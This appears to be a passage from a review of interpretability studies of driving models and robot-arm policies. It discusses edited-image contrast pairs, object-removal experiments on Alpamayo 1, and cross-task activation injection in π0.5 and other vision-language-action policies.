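*SparseWAM* uses four types of edit, which remove the vehicle ahead, insert a pedestrian, turn day into night, or add heavy rain. Two annotators rejected only 1.82% of the first attempts, about 29 of 1,600 images, and the team replaced these until each type had 400 valid pairs.

The team chose base images that were easy to edit: daytime frames with a vehicle 5 to 30 metres ahead in the same lane for removals, and frames with an empty road ahead for insertions. They measured only how far each edit moved the network's internal description of the scene, and did not check the planned path. Removing or inserting objects moved this description 1.41 times as far as changing the light or weather did, compared with 0.43 times for a general-purpose vision network. The team takes this as a sign that the network attends to what matters for driving. But a careful driver slows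 down in heavy rain, so some sensitivity to the weather is desirable.

Harder edits fail much more often. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficImag*, tested four image editors on pictures from fixed roadside cameras, with 60 removals and 60 insertions for each:

| Editor | Successful removals | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 85.0% | 71.7% |
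| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 81.7% | 68.3% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 75.0% | 58.3% |

Removing a vehicle only requires filling the gap with plausible road, but an inserted vehicle has to be in the requested lane, face the right way, be the right size for its distance, touch the road, and match the light. Without checking, nearly one in four insertions would give a faulty pair, even with the best editor. Discarding the failures solves this but biases the sample towards scenes that are easy to edit.

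Editing whole videos is harder still. Li and colleagues asked video generators to continue an edited scene for eight seconds. A video counted as successful only if the edit was correct and lasted, the chosen vehicle followed its route, vehicles passed in the right order, and everything else stayed as it was. The best generator succeeded in 55.0% of cases, rising to 76.7% when it was given a corrected first frame and corrected instructions. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping the scene consistent over time. The study didn't run a driving policy on any of these images or videos, but its results suggest that generating a whole edited drive is not yet a dependable way to make contrast pairs.

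### Thousands of removals and an unstable ranking

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, built the largest of these sets, Counter-nuScenes. They took 210 street scenes, each from the moment with the most visible objects, and used an image generator to remove the detected objects one at a time, producing 3,062 edited images. The paper describes no human check of these images, so the share of faulty edits is unknown.

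They gave the images to Alpamayo 1, a related driving model, and measured how far its average predicted path moved. Removing a bus shifted the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Among the traffic lights whose colour a program could identify, removing a red one moved the path much more (0.76 metres) than removing a green one (0.23). Traffic lights are small, so their ranking above people and cars suggests that the model responds to more than the size of the edit.

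The results for individual objects are much less reliable. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. The model generates its paths partly at random, so the team ran everything with three random seeds. Only 39.7% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three when the seed changed. With about fifteen objects per scene, random rankings would give at most 20%, so the rankings contain some information. But a claim about one object could easily change with the seed.

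Panda and colleagues take the instability as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. This is plausible in a busy street, where a red light and a person on the crosswalk are both reasons to stop, so removing one still leaves the other. But random variation would also change the rankings. Running the *unedited* image with different seeds would show how far the path moves by chance. The paraphrase serves as the same kind of control for edited reasoning.

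The experiment also blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image. Both the original and edited inputs in each pair were therefore unlike what such a model normally receives, however realistic the inpainting was.

Panda and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after each removal. In about 17% of cases, the summary passed to the path-generating part of the model changed by less than the median amount, but the accuracy of the predicted path changed by more than the median amount. They suggest that some information reaches the path by another route. However, if the two measures were unrelated, 25% of cases would fall in this group. Finding such a route would require intervening on the activations.

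### Injecting one task into another

All these driving edits test a plan made at one instant. Nobody drives the planned path, so the planner never receives the images its actions would produce. If it braked a little too late, the next image would show the light closer, and the planner might correct the error or make it worse. To find out which, researchers have to compare whole *rollouts*, episodes in which a policy acts and each action affects the next observation.

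*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares rollouts of robot arms. Five of its policies take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. This is a different team from Grant, Han and colleagues, who studied divergent activations.

As with past motion in driving, the effect of editing one input depends on the information in the other inputs. On one set of tasks, where the scene made the goal fairly clear, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 100% of the time with the instruction and 96% without it. On tasks where one scene allowed several goals, removing the instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. Someone who tested only the first set might wrongly conclude that the policy ignores language.

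The main experiment asks what the activations specify while the arm is working. They might specify an object, such as "the soup can", which would apply wherever the can is. Or they might specify a movement to a certain place. Ordinary recordings can't separate the two if the can is always in its usual place. The team extended activation patching to whole episodes:

1. Let the policy complete task A, and store the activations of the chosen layers at every step.
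2. Start task B, with its own scene and its own instruction.
3. At every step, overwrite those activations with the ones stored at the same step of task A.
4. Let the arm move, take new images, and continue until the recording of task A runs out.

To score the result, they compared the direction of each movement with the movements in normal runs of both tasks. If a_inj is the movement under injection, the measure is

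cos(a_inj, a_A) − cos(a_inj, a_B),

which is positive if the movement is more like task A. The *override rate* is the share of positive values after leaving out near-ties, meaning values between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Policy | Episodes | Success at task B under injection | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
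| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |

Leaving out near-ties makes little difference for π0.5, where they account for 0.3% of steps, but they make up 60% of steps for X-VLA. An arm moving at random would score 50%. When Grant and colleagues injected a random direction of the same size into π0.5, the rate was 50% in one test and 45.5% in a larger one. The arm failed at its own task more often than usual but didn't perform the other task. The original injected activations were far outside the policy's normal range, but the random ones were at least as far outside it, so an unusual internal state isn't enough to make the arm carry out task A.

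SmolVLA's average combines two opposite results, which is why it looks like no effect by that standard. Injecting into the part that generates movements gave a rate of 78.6%, and the arm reached for the wrong places. Injecting into the part that processes images and language gave 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled. The team attributes SmolVLA's resistance to the way it interleaves the two parts, but the intervention was also weaker in this policy, which may partly explain the lower rate. It replaced only what one component added to the running sum, whereas in the other policies it replaced a layer's whole output.

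The team also tested ACT, a policy that takes no instructions, as a control. Injecting one task's activations into another left its movements identical down to the last bit. The overwritten values probably never affected the output, since even a small influence should have changed some digits. Grant and colleagues therefore don't count the result as evidence about ACT's behaviour. An override rate of 0% can indicate resistance only if the intervention demonstrably changes something.

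The very high rate for π0.5 needs similar caution. The part of π0.5 that generates movements has 18 layers, and the injection replaced the output of the last two at all 50 positions that carry the planned movements. After that, the network does little except convert the activations into movements. The arm should therefore repeat task A almost regardless of how the earlier layers represent the task, just as the first move's target square was bound to matter in the last layers of the chess network. We would learn more about how the policy chooses where to go by injecting into earlier layers, while it can still use the image.

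### Moving the object

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real robot arm, using a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They injected the activations for putting a soft toy in a bowl while the instruction was to stack two blocks, and the other way round:

| Injected activations | Block-stacking injected | Toy-in-bowl injected |
|---|---|---|
| from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
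| none | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The numbers are counts of trials in which the arm performed the injected task. The team then moved the object used in the recording 10 to 15 cm and injected the activations again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording, closed its gripper once, and released there. It picked up another block if one was there and otherwise grasped at the air.

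A single edited image can't easily give this result. If an edit replaces the toy with a block in the same place, an arm that is looking for a place and one that is looking for whatever object is there both reach for the same spot. If a new instruction names a different object, the object and the place change together. Moving the toy changes its place and nothing else, so the two explanations predict movements to points 10 to 15 cm apart:

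| Change to the scene | If the activations specify the object | If they specify the place |
|---|---|---|
| another object in the old place | the arm doesn't pick it up | the arm picks it up |
| the same object in a new place | the arm goes to the new place | the arm goes to the old place |

The trials match the right-hand column in both rows. They also show what happens after a miss, which a plan made from one image can't show. The camera still shows the toy on the table, and a policy could normally respond by trying again. Here the injection prevented the policy from responding because it replaced the late activations at every step. Stopping the injection after the first failed grasp would show whether the policy can recover.

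The test shows that the late layers of π0.5 encode a movement that nothing afterwards adjusts to the scene, but not that the policy as a whole ignores where objects are. Without injection, the same arm went to the moved object, so some earlier part of the network must have used its new position.

Moving an object without injecting anything is a more direct test of the whole policy, and the results vary. Grant and colleagues describe a policy in simulation that put a can of soup on the floor after they moved the basket 5 cm. They also cite a benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which two other policies failed every task after small changes in position, while π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. The physical arm handled a larger displacement. The policies had different training and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show why their results varied.

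The "place" is also ambiguous. Grant and colleagues believe the movement is tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace, but acknowledge that it might be tied to the rest of the scene, which stayed put. Shifting the whole scene together would distinguish these possibilities, but they did not try it. A simpler possibility is that π0.5 repeats the same movements without using coordinates. In simulation, it outputs small displacements of the arm, and repeating these from the same starting point leads to the same place. Starting the arm from a different position would test this.
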